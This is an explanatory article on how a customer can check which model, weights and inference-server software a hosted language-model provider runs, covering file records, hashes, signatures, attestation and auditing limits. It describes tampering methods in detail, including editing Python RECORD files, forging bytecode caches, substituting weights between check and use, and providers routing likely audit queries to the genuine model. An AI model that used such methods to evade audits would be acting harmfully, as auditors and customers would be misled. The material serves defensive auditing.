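# Evidence of what software a system runs: local file records, signed provenance and remote attestation

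## What does it mean to know which configuration a system runs?

Anyone who uses a program on somebody else's computer normally takes the operator's word for what that program is. Several computer security methods can help check this claim. Package managers keep lists of the files they install, with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) for most of them. Software publishers sign statements about how they built a package. Some processors sign reports of the software that a machine started. Each method supports only part of an operator's claim, and how far to rely on it depends on who might want to falsify the evidence.

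Suppose a provider sells access to a language model over the internet and says exactly what it runs. The model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download its trained parameters (the weights). It has 70 billion parameters, and the provider says it took them from the publisher's repository at a named commit, an identifier for one exact version of the repository's contents. The provider also says that it runs the weights at the full precision at which the publisher released them, 16 bits per weight, and that its inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, is a particular numbered release. Finally, it says that it uses no adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. A customer sends a prompt and receives some text. How could the customer know that the provider's claims are true?

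If "configuration" means everything that determines how a deployed system behaves, it includes the code, libraries, weights, adapters, launch options, hardware settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text). The provider's claim covers only part of this. The provider has promised nothing about its system prompt, so evidence that confirmed the whole claim would still not show the customer what that prompt contains.

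Providers have reasons to depart from such claims. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list the obvious one, cost, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* At 16 bits per weight, the model in the example takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory. Quantizing it to 8 bits, which rounds each weight to a coarser value, halves that. They also describe a provider that doesn't intend to cheat but sends requests to a different variant of the model because the advertised one is overloaded.

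### Why the answers alone do not settle it

The customer could try to recognise the model from its output. This works when the substituted model is very different from the original. Cai and colleagues report that text classifiers in earlier work told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time. They trained the same kind of classifier to tell each of four models from its own 8-bit version, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is did no better. Replies named at most a family and a developer, and a system prompt telling the model to call itself LLaMA often changed even that.

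Statistical tests compare many outputs from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model. For the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tried, one such test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is how often it would falsely flag an honest provider. It did better on larger models, but not when the provider mixed answers from the genuine model with answers from the substitute. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word gives stronger evidence, but 4 of the 11 providers in their March 2025 survey did not disclose them.

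A later test, presented in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only one call per prompt and uses ordinary-looking queries, which makes the audit harder for a provider to notice. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still describes methods that rely only on output behaviour or style as often fragile under realistic substitution. Even a perfect output test would verify only part of a claim about configuration, because two releases of an inference server can produce indistinguishable text while one of them has a security hole.

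### Built, stored, loaded, answered

The alternative is to look for evidence about the system itself. The provider's single sentence contains claims about four different moments.

- Built: a publisher produced the weights file, and a project compiled the inference server from its source code.
- Stored: the provider copied those files, and no others in their place, onto a disk.
- Loaded: a process read the files into memory and started with certain launch options.
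- Answered: one process, on one machine, produced the reply to this customer's prompt.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A project may build its release correctly while the provider installs last year's version. The right 16-bit file may be on the disk while a launch option makes the inference server round the weights to 8 bits as it loads them. A correctly loaded model may be running on one machine while a load balancer sends the customer's prompt to another.

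*Attestation* (Guttman, Herzog and colleagues, 2008), a report by researchers at MITRE and the US National Security Agency, sets out five principles, the first of which is that information about a machine should reflect the running system and not just the images on its disk. Even the software running in a machine's memory may not be what produced a given answer, and this gap matters more for a hosted service than for the single machines the report mostly considers. In one scheme that Cai and colleagues analyse, the provider sends each query to the genuine model with probability *p* and to a cheaper one otherwise, so an inspector who examined the genuine model's machine would find nothing wrong.

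### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share one. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the US government's specification of the common hash functions, describes using digests to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated. A digest cannot reveal earlier changes. If an intruder altered the weights before anyone hashed them, the digest will match the altered weights.

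Hashing a 140-gigabyte file means reading all of it, which is inconvenient for someone who wants to check one piece. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the pieces separately and then hashing the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With eight blocks, B0 to B7, it looks like this:

```
                      R
              /               \
          Q0123               Q4567
         /     \             /     \
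      P01       P23       P45       P67
      / \       / \       / \       / \
    L0   L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7
    |    |    |    |    |    |    |    |
    B0   B1   B2   B3   B4   B5   B6   B7
```

Each L is the hash of the block beneath it, and every higher value is the hash of the two values below it joined together. Suppose a checker already holds the root R from a source it trusts and receives block B5. The only other values it needs are L4, P67 and Q0123. It hashes B5 to get L5, hashes L4 with L5 to get P45, hashes P45 with P67 to get Q4567, and hashes Q0123 with Q4567 to get a root. If this root equals R, B5 is the block R commits to. Changing a single bit in B5 would change L5, P45, Q4567 and the root.

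The saving grows with file size. The 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, yet checking one takes at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. *RFC 9162*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, adds a byte of value 0 to the front of every block before hashing it and a byte of value 1 to the front of every joined pair of hashes. Without these different prefixes, someone could present a pair of inner hashes as a block of data.

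### Signatures, certificates and transparency logs

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In practice the holder signs a digest of the file because it is usually much smaller than the file itself, as NIST, the US standards institute, noted in an earlier version of its hash standard. If the file changes, so does its digest, and the check fails.

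A public key is just a number, so the checker has to learn whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name. The signer, usually an organisation called a certification authority, may need a certificate too, so the checker follows a chain of certificates until it reaches a key it already holds and trusts.

Certification authorities sometimes issue certificates they should not, by mistake or after a break-in. A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed entries that lets people find these certificates. If browsers accept only logged certificates, a forger has to publish the forgery in the log, where the owner of the domain name can find it. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not prevent misissuance, so the benefit depends on somebody checking them.

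The log is a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders check that entries are only ever added. Suppose the tree above is a log, and a watcher recorded its root, Q0123, when it had four entries. Given Q4567, the watcher can combine the two hashes, get R, and so confirm that the eight-entry log still begins with the same four entries. The watcher cannot use this check to rule out that the log shows one consistent history to some people and a different one to others. Laurie and colleagues leave that problem outside their specification and advise treating each log as a trusted third party.

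### Measurements, nonces and roots of trust

Hashes and signatures can be used to check files anywhere, but evidence about a running machine also requires measurements and reference values. A measurement is a hash of software or settings, taken before either is used and stored where later software cannot rewrite it. Something else must hash a program before it runs, because a malicious program, once running, can falsify whatever it can reach. A measurement is useful only when the checker compares it with a reference value, which is the measurement the checker expects. The reference value must come from somewhere other than the machine being tested.

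A nonce is a fresh random value that the checker sends with its request. The machine includes the nonce in the report that it signs, which stops anyone from replaying an earlier good report. The IETF draft specification *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) says the purpose is to let the checker tell that the machine generated the evidence for the current check. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's general architecture for such reports, adds that the values inside a report may be much older than the signature over them. For instance, a machine may take measurements as it starts and keep them until a checker asks, so a nonce can show that the signature is recent without showing that the measurements are.

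Every chain of evidence ends in a root of trust, which is a component, key or organisation that the checker accepts without further evidence. The evidence assumes that the root is trustworthy and cannot prove it. If the root is a chip, the checker is also trusting the chip's manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence is generated about them. A root of trust is unavoidable because, as Guttman and colleagues point out, a checker cannot rely only on a machine's own report to find out whether that machine can be believed.

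### Integrity, origin and currency

People often call a file or a server "verified" without saying which of three properties they mean. Integrity means that something has not changed. Origin means knowing who made it. Currency means that a statement is true now, and true of this machine.

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one that was hashed. It does not show where the file came from, because anyone can compute a hash. If the customer downloads the weights and their hash from the same web page, an intruder who controls the page can replace both, and they will still match. A signature also shows where the file came from, provided the signer has kept the private key secret.

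Neither shows whether a release is up to date. The inference-server project's signature on a two-year-old release remains valid after researchers find a flaw in that release. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an IETF architecture for signed statements about software supply chains, notes that a signature may still verify after the signed information has turned out to be unreliable, and may stop verifying when it expires, even if the signed item is still good.

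A report on a machine's configuration can be genuine and current but describe the wrong machine. A report from a correctly configured server does not help a customer whose prompt went to the server beside it. Reports also go out of date. Guttman and colleagues suggest that one check might justify trusting a machine for the next 15 minutes but not for a day.

### A mistake, an intruder, an operator

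The value of a piece of evidence also depends on what might have gone wrong. In the mildest case, the provider has made an honest mistake. For example, its deployment script may have fetched the newest version of the model instead of the named commit, or an engineer may have left an adapter on after a test. Nobody is falsifying anything, so even an unsigned record on the provider's own disk can reveal the error.

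An intruder who can write to the disk is harder to deal with, because they can alter a file and then change its recorded hash to match. Unsigned records therefore give almost no protection against an intruder who thinks to do this. Signatures give better protection because the intruder does not have the publisher's private key. But if the program that checks the signature runs on the same machine, the intruder may replace that program too. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, note that malware can gain full administrative rights and hide from security tools.

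An operator who wants to mislead has all these powers without needing to break in. The operator chooses what to install, runs whatever does the checking, and decides which machine an auditor gets to see. One strategy that Cai and colleagues analyse is to recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. The operator can also falsify reports from ordinary software. Thomas and colleagues observe that, without hardware support, a remote checker would receive the same report from an operating system that falsifies it. Evidence that can be trusted despite a dishonest operator therefore needs a signing key that the operator cannot extract or misuse, even though the operator owns the hardware containing the key and can open it. Birkholz and colleagues warn in *RFC 9334* that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

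Thomas and colleagues treat checking a system's configuration as a game, which the adversary wins if the checker approves a corrupted system. A checker that approves nothing never loses this game, but it is useless. No design wins against an adversary of unlimited power, so they recommend stating which adversaries a design is meant to withstand, because a claim that a server is verified is incomplete without that information.

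### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" is easily misread because it has several meanings in this field. Engineers who work on software supply chains, including those who use the build security framework SLSA, use it for a signed statement about how somebody produced a package. Hardware engineers use it for a signed report of what a machine started. Birkholz and colleagues quote an official definition of each kind in *RFC 9943* and advise writers to qualify the term. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word more loosely, for assurances about an AI model's performance or fairness, on a page that also covers secure hardware.

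The confusion does harm, because a provider that holds "attestations" for its inference server may have evidence only of how a project built it, and none of what is running. Separate names avoid this:

- Installed-file record: a list, kept on the machine itself, of the files that a package installed, usually with their hashes and sizes, and not signed. Python's RECORD file is an example.
- Provenance statement: a signed statement of which build system produced an artifact (a package or a weights file, for instance), from which source and by which steps.
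- Remote attestation: a procedure in which hardware signs a report of the software that a machine started, for a distant party to check.
- Trusted execution environment (TEE): a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
- Confidential virtual machine: a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted against the host.

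## What can a record of installed files and their hashes establish?

Many inference servers are Python packages, which are usually distributed as wheels, ZIP archives with a fixed layout. Most people download wheels from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository, with an installer called pip. When pip unpacks a wheel, it writes a file named RECORD to the disk, listing the files it installed. RECORD can help test one part of the provider's claim, that its inference server is a particular numbered release. It normally doesn't help check the weights, because providers download those separately.

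### The format of RECORD

The format dates from 2009. Under PyPA's *Recording installed projects*, the specification that the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) maintains, each line has three fields separated by commas: a file's path, the hash of its contents and its size in bytes. These lines come from the specification's sample, which describes a code formatter called Black:

```
__pycache__/black.cpython-38.pyc,,
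black-19.10b0.dist-info/RECORD,,
black.py,sha256=45IF72OgNfF8WpeNHnxV2QGfbCLubV5Xjl55cI65kYs,140161
blib2to3/__init__.py,sha256=9_8wL9Scv8_Cs8HJyJHGvx1vwXErsuvlsAqNZLcJQR0,8
```

The hash field gives the name of the hash function, here SHA-256, followed by the digest in letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. RECORD must list every file of the installed package except compiled bytecode (.pyc files), which Python generates from the source files to speed up loading.

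The hash and size may be blank for any file. PyPA discourages this for ordinary files because it prevents anyone from verifying the installation, but a record with every hash and size blank would still conform. These fields are often blank for bytecode files, as in the first line above, although two other bytecode files in the same sample have hashes. They are also blank on RECORD's own line, because writing a file's hash into that file changes its contents and therefore its hash.

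The RECORD file itself is optional too. Viktorin (2020) explained in *PEP 627*, one of the proposals through which Python's developers change its standards, that Linux distributions install many Python packages through their own package systems. Those systems already keep track of files, and a second list would easily become inconsistent with theirs. Viktorin thought a missing record was better than a wrong one. He also wrote that RECORD is mainly for uninstallation, which requires a complete list of the files to delete but not their hashes. Some tools remove or rename RECORD to stop other tools from changing a package they manage. An auditor who finds no RECORD therefore can't assume that someone has tampered with the package.

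### METADATA, INSTALLER and direct_url.json

RECORD sits in a directory named after the package and its version, with the suffix `.dist-info`. The only mandatory file there is METADATA, which contains the name, the version and other descriptive details. Commands such as `pip list` take the version numbers they print from this metadata. Someone could therefore make an old release of the inference server appear as a new one by editing the version line in METADATA.

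The INSTALLER file is a single line naming the tool that installed the package, such as "pip". PyPA's specification restricts it to informational use.

An installer must create direct_url.json when somebody installs a package from a specific address, such as a source repository, and must not create it when they request the package by name and version. If an engineer installed the inference server from the company's modified copy of the source code, METADATA may still show the official version number, but direct_url.json gives the address of the modified copy. The absence of direct_url.json suggests that the package was installed by name, but doesn't show which package index supplied it, since a company can run its own.

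### Altering a file, then altering its line

The file `blib2to3/__init__.py` in the sample is eight bytes long. Suppose an intruder deletes its contents and leaves an empty file. (A real intruder would more likely insert code, but anyone can look up the SHA-256 digest of an empty file, which makes this example easy to repeat.) A checker that recomputes the hash now finds this:

```
in RECORD:   sha256=9_8wL9Scv8_Cs8HJyJHGvx1vwXErsuvlsAqNZLcJQR0   8 bytes
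on disk:     sha256=47DEQpj8HBSa-_TImW-5JCeuQeRkm5NMpJWZG3hSuFU   0 bytes
```

Both the hash and the size differ, so the check fails. The intruder then opens RECORD in a text editor and replaces the file's line with a new one:

```
blib2to3/__init__.py,sha256=47DEQpj8HBSa-_TImW-5JCeuQeRkm5NMpJWZG3hSuFU,0
```

If an intruder changes an installed file and updates its hash in RECORD, the check still passes. RECORD's own line has no hash, so the checker can't detect that RECORD was edited. Editing it normally requires no extra access, because it is stored alongside the package's files under the same permissions.

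A developer on a Python mailing list asked what would stop an attacker from changing RECORD to match a modified file. Kluyver (2018), in *Removing wheel signing features from the wheel library*, agreed that nothing would unless RECORD could also be verified, for example with signatures or with hashes of RECORD distributed separately. He called its hashes "a foundation for building security systems, not a security system in themselves".

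The intruder may not even need to compute a hash. *The missing `pip integrity` command*, a short published script that recomputes the hashes in RECORD, skips any file whose hash field is blank. The intruder could get a modified file past such a checker by deleting the file's hash from RECORD.

An attacker can also evade the check by adding a file, because a checker that works through RECORD checks only the files listed there. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes malicious packages, found in 2026, that installed a startup hook, a file whose code Python runs every time it starts. The hook remained after the user uninstalled the package. Uninstallers delete the files RECORD lists, so the hook was presumably not listed. If so, recomputing every hash in RECORD would have missed it too.

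### Reading, recomputing and comparing

An operator who claims to have "checked the installed packages" may have done any of several things. The simplest is to read the record, by running `pip list` or opening RECORD. Neither hashes any files, so if someone has edited `black.py` since installation, its line in RECORD will look the same as before.

Recomputing the hashes and comparing them with RECORD detects that edit, as well as a damaged disk or an upgrade that stopped halfway. But the reference values come from the machine under test, so the second step of the tampering example succeeds.

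Comparing the files with a reference held elsewhere removes that weakness. The reference might be a hash on the package index, a hash in a lockfile (a file that fixes the exact version of every package a project needs, often with hashes), or a freshly downloaded copy of the wheel. However, the index and the lockfile normally give a hash of the whole wheel, which can't be recomputed from the unpacked files left on the server. *Draft PEP*, a proposal to store the original archive's hash during installation, points out that Pipenv, a tool that manages Python environments, fetches hashes from the index after installing. The hashes in its lockfile may therefore not belong to the archive that the machine installed.

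An auditor can get around this by downloading the wheel again on a machine they trust. They check the wheel against the hash in the lockfile, unpack it, hash each file, and compare the results with hashes of the files on the provider's disk. In the Black example, the fresh copy of `blib2to3/__init__.py` would still have the digest beginning `9_8w`, so the auditor would find the change even though the intruder had updated RECORD to match the altered file.

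The result depends on who supplied the reference and when. If the provider writes a lockfile after the intrusion, using the files then on the server, the lockfile only repeats the provider's own evidence.

### Why an honest record can differ from the wheel's

Comparing the RECORD inside a wheel with the installed one is of limited use, because the two often differ even after an ordinary installation. The installer adds files that were not in the wheel, such as INSTALLER, compiled bytecode and small launcher programs that let users start the package from the command line. Most installers then add these files to RECORD so that uninstalling will work, as PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains.

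Some files also change during installation. A script in a wheel may begin with the placeholder `#!python`, which the installer replaces with the location of Python on that machine. In an old copy of pip's source code hosted by NetApp, the function that makes this replacement includes a programmer's comment that the hashes in RECORD will need updating.

The contents of RECORD also depend on the installer's version. According to PyPA's *Changelog* for the tool "installer", a December 2022 release corrected how the tool encoded hashes, so records from before that correction could fail a strict check even if nobody had changed the files. In March 2026, the tool began sorting entries before writing RECORD and stopped installing compiled bytecode from wheels.

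The auditor should therefore compare individual files and expect to explain a few differences. Launchers and rewritten scripts need particular attention, since an intruder could hide a change among the legitimate ones. The auditor can check them by installing the same wheel on a clean machine, with the same installer and in the same location, and comparing the results.

### What installers check

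According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip does not check for remote tampering by default. It checks each download against the hash that PyPI supplies, but only to detect corruption, because the hash, like the package, comes from a remote server.

Pip's hash-checking mode uses hashes from a local requirements file instead. A project writes down the exact version of each package and one or more hashes of its archive, and pip refuses to install an archive that doesn't match. If one package has a hash, every package must have one, including indirect dependencies, because otherwise an attacker could put malicious code in a package without a hash. Since version 26.2, a user can turn this rule off with the option `--no-require-hashes`, and pip then checks only the packages that have hashes. An earlier 2026 release let packages take their hashes from a separate constraints file.

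When pip reuses a cached wheel that it built from source code, hash-checking mode compares the required hash with the hash of that source code, which pip stored beside the wheel in a file named origin.json. Someone who altered the wheel but left origin.json alone could therefore get the altered wheel past the check.

All of these checks apply to the archive, before or during installation. They don't establish whether the unpacked files match RECORD, and here practice has long differed from the specification. The wheel format requires installation to fail if any file in the archive, other than RECORD itself and its signatures, is missing from RECORD or has the wrong hash there. *PEP 815* (Schütze and Woodruff, 2025) reports that neither pip nor uv, another popular installer, validates those hashes. At least one publisher has uploaded wheels with every hash in the wrong encoding, and pip installed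 them.

Pip's issue 4705 concerns this gap, and in February 2026 a contributor opened pull request 13816 to close it. An earlier, more modest pull request, *Do basic syntax checks on the RECORD file when installing a wheel*, would have pip check that RECORD is properly formed. Its author looked for possible breakage by trying to parse the records in 4,399 wheels from the 5,000 most popular packages. PyPA's "installer" has gone further. Since March 2026 it has offered a `--validate-record` option to validate a wheel's record.

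A compulsory check adds little security against simple substitution, because anyone who can alter a file in a wheel can also alter the RECORD beside it, as in the tampering example. But a weakness that came to light in 2025 gives a reason to check anyway. A ZIP archive describes its contents twice, in a header before each file and in a central directory at the end. If the two descriptions disagree, different programs can unpack different files from the same archive. PyPI acted after researchers found that uv extracted some archives differently from installers that rely on Python's standard ZIP library. A reviewer might inspect harmless code while users installed something else from an archive with the same hash. If the two programs extracted different contents for the same path, at most one version could match the hash in RECORD, so a check would expose the other.

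### What PyPI checks on upload

PyPI responded by rejecting archives with duplicate file names, mismatched descriptions or extra data at the end. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness through PyPI. It also began emailing publishers whose wheels did not match their RECORD files, and said it would reject such wheels from 1 February 2026.

Few publishers had much to change. Of the 15,000 most downloaded packages, 13,468 offered wheels, and 13,460 of these had no problems with the ZIP format or RECORD. Of the other eight, four had files missing from RECORD, two had mismatches between RECORD and the ZIP headers, and two had duplicate files.

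It is less clear whether PyPI began rejecting wheels with RECORD mismatches as planned. The restrictions on wheels in PyPI's *Archive Formats* cover the structure of the ZIP file and do not mention RECORD. Late in 2026, PyPI announced that it had added stricter upload checks over the preceding months and would add more.

Even a strict upload check would establish only that a wheel is internally consistent, which a malicious wheel can also be. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two credential-stealing releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The malicious code was in a startup hook inside the package. An installer would ordinarily have listed that hook in RECORD with a correct hash, and a comparison with a fresh copy of the same wheel would have found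 no difference. Requiring the hash of the last clean release, 1.26.0, would have protected a project, but only until someone updated the requirement to a malicious release.

### Signatures inside the wheel

The wheel format was designed to allow a package to include a signature on RECORD, either as a JSON Web Signature in RECORD.jws or as an S/MIME signature, the kind used for email, in RECORD.p7s. Because RECORD holds the hashes of the other files, one signature on it could cover the whole package. But the installer must also compare the files with RECORD, or someone could replace a file without invalidating the signature. The signature also could not protect a package once it was installed, because installers amend RECORD and the signature would no longer match.

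By 2018 developers were discussing whether to remove signing from the library that builds wheels. In the same thread as Kluyver, Smith (2018) argued that a feature that is supposed to provide security but doesn't has negative value. Another participant noted that there was still no way to specify which keys to trust.

The two files stayed in the specification for years afterwards and continued to mislead people. *Discouraging/deprecating PEP 427-style signatures?*, a 2025 discussion, describes users who confused them with the newer provenance statements that PyPI hosts separately from the wheel. One participant wanted to deprecate the hashes in RECORD as well, to make clear that nobody should rely on them.

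Schütze and Woodruff's December 2025 proposal dealt only with the signature files. To find out whether anyone used them, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found about 635,000 RECORD files in package metadata directories, 8 distinct RECORD.jws files and no RECORD.p7s files. In *PEP 815*'s discussion thread, konstin explained that GitHub has these files because people accidentally upload their installed packages or unpacked wheels along with their own code. The search is therefore an informal sample that would miss private company systems, so konstin also queried a dataset of files on PyPI and asked any users of the signatures to come forward.

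Python's developers resolved the proposal on 28 January 2026. Tools that build wheels must no longer add the signature files, and installers should not try to verify them. The hashes in RECORD remain part of the standard.

### Linux packages, container images and model caches

Linux distributions keep similar records for the software they install. On Debian, `dpkg --verify` hashes installed files and compares the results with values that came with each package and are stored in a local database. The manual for debsums, another Debian tool for checking installed files, describes it as mainly useful for finding files that an administrator has modified or a faulty disk has damaged, and of limited use for security. On distributions that use the RPM format, `rpm --verify` also compares permissions and ownership, which RECORD has no fields for, so it can reveal that someone has made a private file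 readable by everyone. Both systems share RECORD's weakness because an administrator can rewrite the local database.

Container images, which package a program with the other files it needs, have a more useful structure because one hash, the image's digest, covers the whole image. The digest is the hash of a manifest, a short document that lists the hashes of the image's settings and of each layer of files. A customer can keep a copy of the digest elsewhere. The Open Container Initiative, which maintains the image format, recommends checking content from untrusted sources against its digest before using it. This verifies a download, but it doesn't show which image a provider's server runs. If the provider simply copies the digest of the promised image into an email, the customer has only the provider's word that the server uses that image. The digest also doesn't cover weights that a container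 may load from a directory outside the image.

For the weights, the nearest equivalent is the cache that a download tool leaves on the disk. The library for Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, stores each downloaded file under a name derived from its hash and groups files in folders named after the commit they came from. A provider could show the customer a folder named after the promised commit even if someone had changed the weights inside it, because changing the weights doesn't change the folder's name. The library has a separate command, `hf cache verify`, that compares cached files with checksums from the repository, but the customer still relies on the provider to run it and report the result honestly.

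### What the record supports against each threat

An installed-file record is most useful for finding honest mistakes. If the provider's deployment script installed last year's inference server, METADATA will show the old version number. If an engineer edited a file while debugging and forgot to restore it, recomputing the hashes will reveal the edit. The checks are quick enough to run after every deployment. They can miss a mistake if the server uses a different copy of the package from the one the provider checked.

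To detect an intruder who has updated RECORD, the auditor needs to compare the installed files with a clean wheel, and should also look for files that no package lists. The auditor should run this comparison from another machine with the server's disk attached, because an intruder who controls the server's operating system can make it return the original contents of an altered file. Linux can also hash files as programs open them and anchor the results in hardware, but that is a form of remote attestation and requires more than a list on a disk.

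A dishonest operator can deceive a customer with an unaltered RECORD by installing the promised release on a spare laptop and sending the customer the resulting file. Every hash is correct, so the auditor's comparison with a fresh wheel succeeds. RECORD contains no secret and nothing that ties it to a particular machine or time, so the customer cannot tell whether it came from the server that answers their prompts. At most, it commits the operator to a precise claim that an inspector with independent access to the server's disk could later disprove.

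## Why can the files be correct while the running system differs?

An auditor can confirm that every installed file and the weights match trusted references and still not know exactly what is running. The customer's replies also depend on which copy of the code the running process loaded, how it was launched, and what has happened to its memory since.

### Which copy of the code is running

A Python program reads each module (a file of code) once, when it first imports it, and then uses the copy in memory. Suppose an engineer upgrades the inference server to close a security hole but forgets to restart it. Every file now matches the new release, but the process still runs the old one, which has the hole. If that process later imports another module for the first time, it loads the new version and runs a mixture of the two releases.

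Python may also load a copy that the auditor never hashed. It looks for a module in a list of directories, in order, and takes the first match:

```
1. /srv/app                                  a copy that someone edited in March
2. /usr/lib/python3.12                       Python's own library
3. /srv/venv/lib/python3.12/site-packages    the clean copy that pip installed
```

RECORD describes the copy in site-packages, but here Python loads the edited copy because its directory comes first in the search path. This can easily happen by accident, because Python normally searches the running script's directory first, and engineers leave old copies there.

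Compiled bytecode causes a similar problem. Python stores the source file's size and modification time in each bytecode file. By default, it reuses the bytecode if those two values still match, without comparing the contents. An intruder can therefore compile an altered `black.py`, write the clean file's size and time into the result, and save it in the cache. Python then runs the altered code even though `black.py` has the right hash. RECORD often has no hash for compiled files, so the auditor should delete the cached bytecode before the server starts. Inference servers may also cache compiled programs for the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic, and the auditor should delete those too.

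### Settings that no package record contains

If a launch option makes the inference server round the weights as it loads them, only the copy in GPU memory changes. With a rounding step of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12 in memory, but the file still matches the publisher's hash.

Environment variables, named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, can also change what the program does. On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library before its own, and functions in that library can replace the originals. Services also fetch settings over the network, such as the share of requests to send to a new model. An operator can change these settings on every server at once without writing to any server's disk.

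An adapter changes the model without changing the weights file. The usual kind adds BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter needs only 262,144 numbers to modify W's 67 million. Some inference servers can load adapters while running, so a check at start-up may miss one.

The system prompt leaves no trace in the package files either, but it can affect the bill. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked many models for today's date through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers. The bill was for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. On later calls, most of the extra tokens came from a cache, so the added text was the same each time. Parikh could not see the text or tell whether OpenRouter or the model's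 developer had added it. A normal bill doesn't rule out added text, since four of OpenAI's models gave the correct date although the bill covered only the 11 tokens of the question.

### Time of check and time of use

Even a check of the right file can fail if the file changes before the program uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Take a deployment script that verifies the weights and then starts the inference server:

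1. The script reads the 140-gigabyte file and computes its hash, which takes 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second.
2. The hash matches the publisher's value.
3. An intruder who has been waiting for the script to finish moves another file to the same path.
4. The inference server opens that path and loads the other file.
5. The intruder puts the original back, so the next check passes too.

It can also happen without an intruder, for example if a scheduled job that copies models from a central store replaces the file at step 3. The remedy is to hash the same bytes that the program will use. The inference server can read the file into memory, hash that copy and load the weights from it rather than rereading the disk. Alternatively, the operating system can verify each block whenever it reads that block from disk.

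These checks work only if the checking program sees the real file. Programs read files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can tell which process made each request. A modified kernel can therefore return the clean file to the hashing program and the altered one to the inference server. The kernel also supplies the list of running processes and their launch options, so the auditor can't rely on those to expose the deception. Reading the disk on another machine avoids this problem, but it would not reveal a kernel that an intruder had modified only in memory.

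### Anthropic's three bugs

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the model. Customers couldn't have hashed Claude's weight files because Anthropic doesn't publish them, but Anthropic's engineers could have.

The first bug was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for a model called Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server,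 so some users were affected much more than others. File hashes on both groups of servers would presumably have matched what Anthropic meant to install there.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Its models then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The weights would still have matched their reference hash. The configuration would have matched too if the engineers had computed its reference hash from the faulty release.

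The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Claude chooses each token at random from the most likely candidates, and the TPU servers used a fast approximate method to find them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled code sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were enabled. Hashing the source code and weights would not have revealed the bug, because both could be as intended.

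Anthropic's tests of answer quality also missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and would start running evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Weights that change in memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge. A Rowhammer attack activates one row of cells very rapidly, which can drain charge from the next row until a bit there flips. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to carry out this attack on the memory of a separate NVIDIA graphics card. They flipped eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

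One flipped bit can ruin a model. A 16-bit weight stores its scale in a few bits called the exponent. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. In five image-recognition models, a single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%.

A hash of the weights file would have matched throughout, because the attack doesn't touch the disk. Hashing the weights in GPU memory could reveal the flip, but the publisher's hash usually wouldn't work as the reference value, since inference servers often split or rearrange weights as they load them.

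The attacker must be able to run programs on the same GPU, which is possible when a cloud company shares one card among several customers. The 2025 attack also required error-correcting memory to be off. This feature stores extra bits so the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

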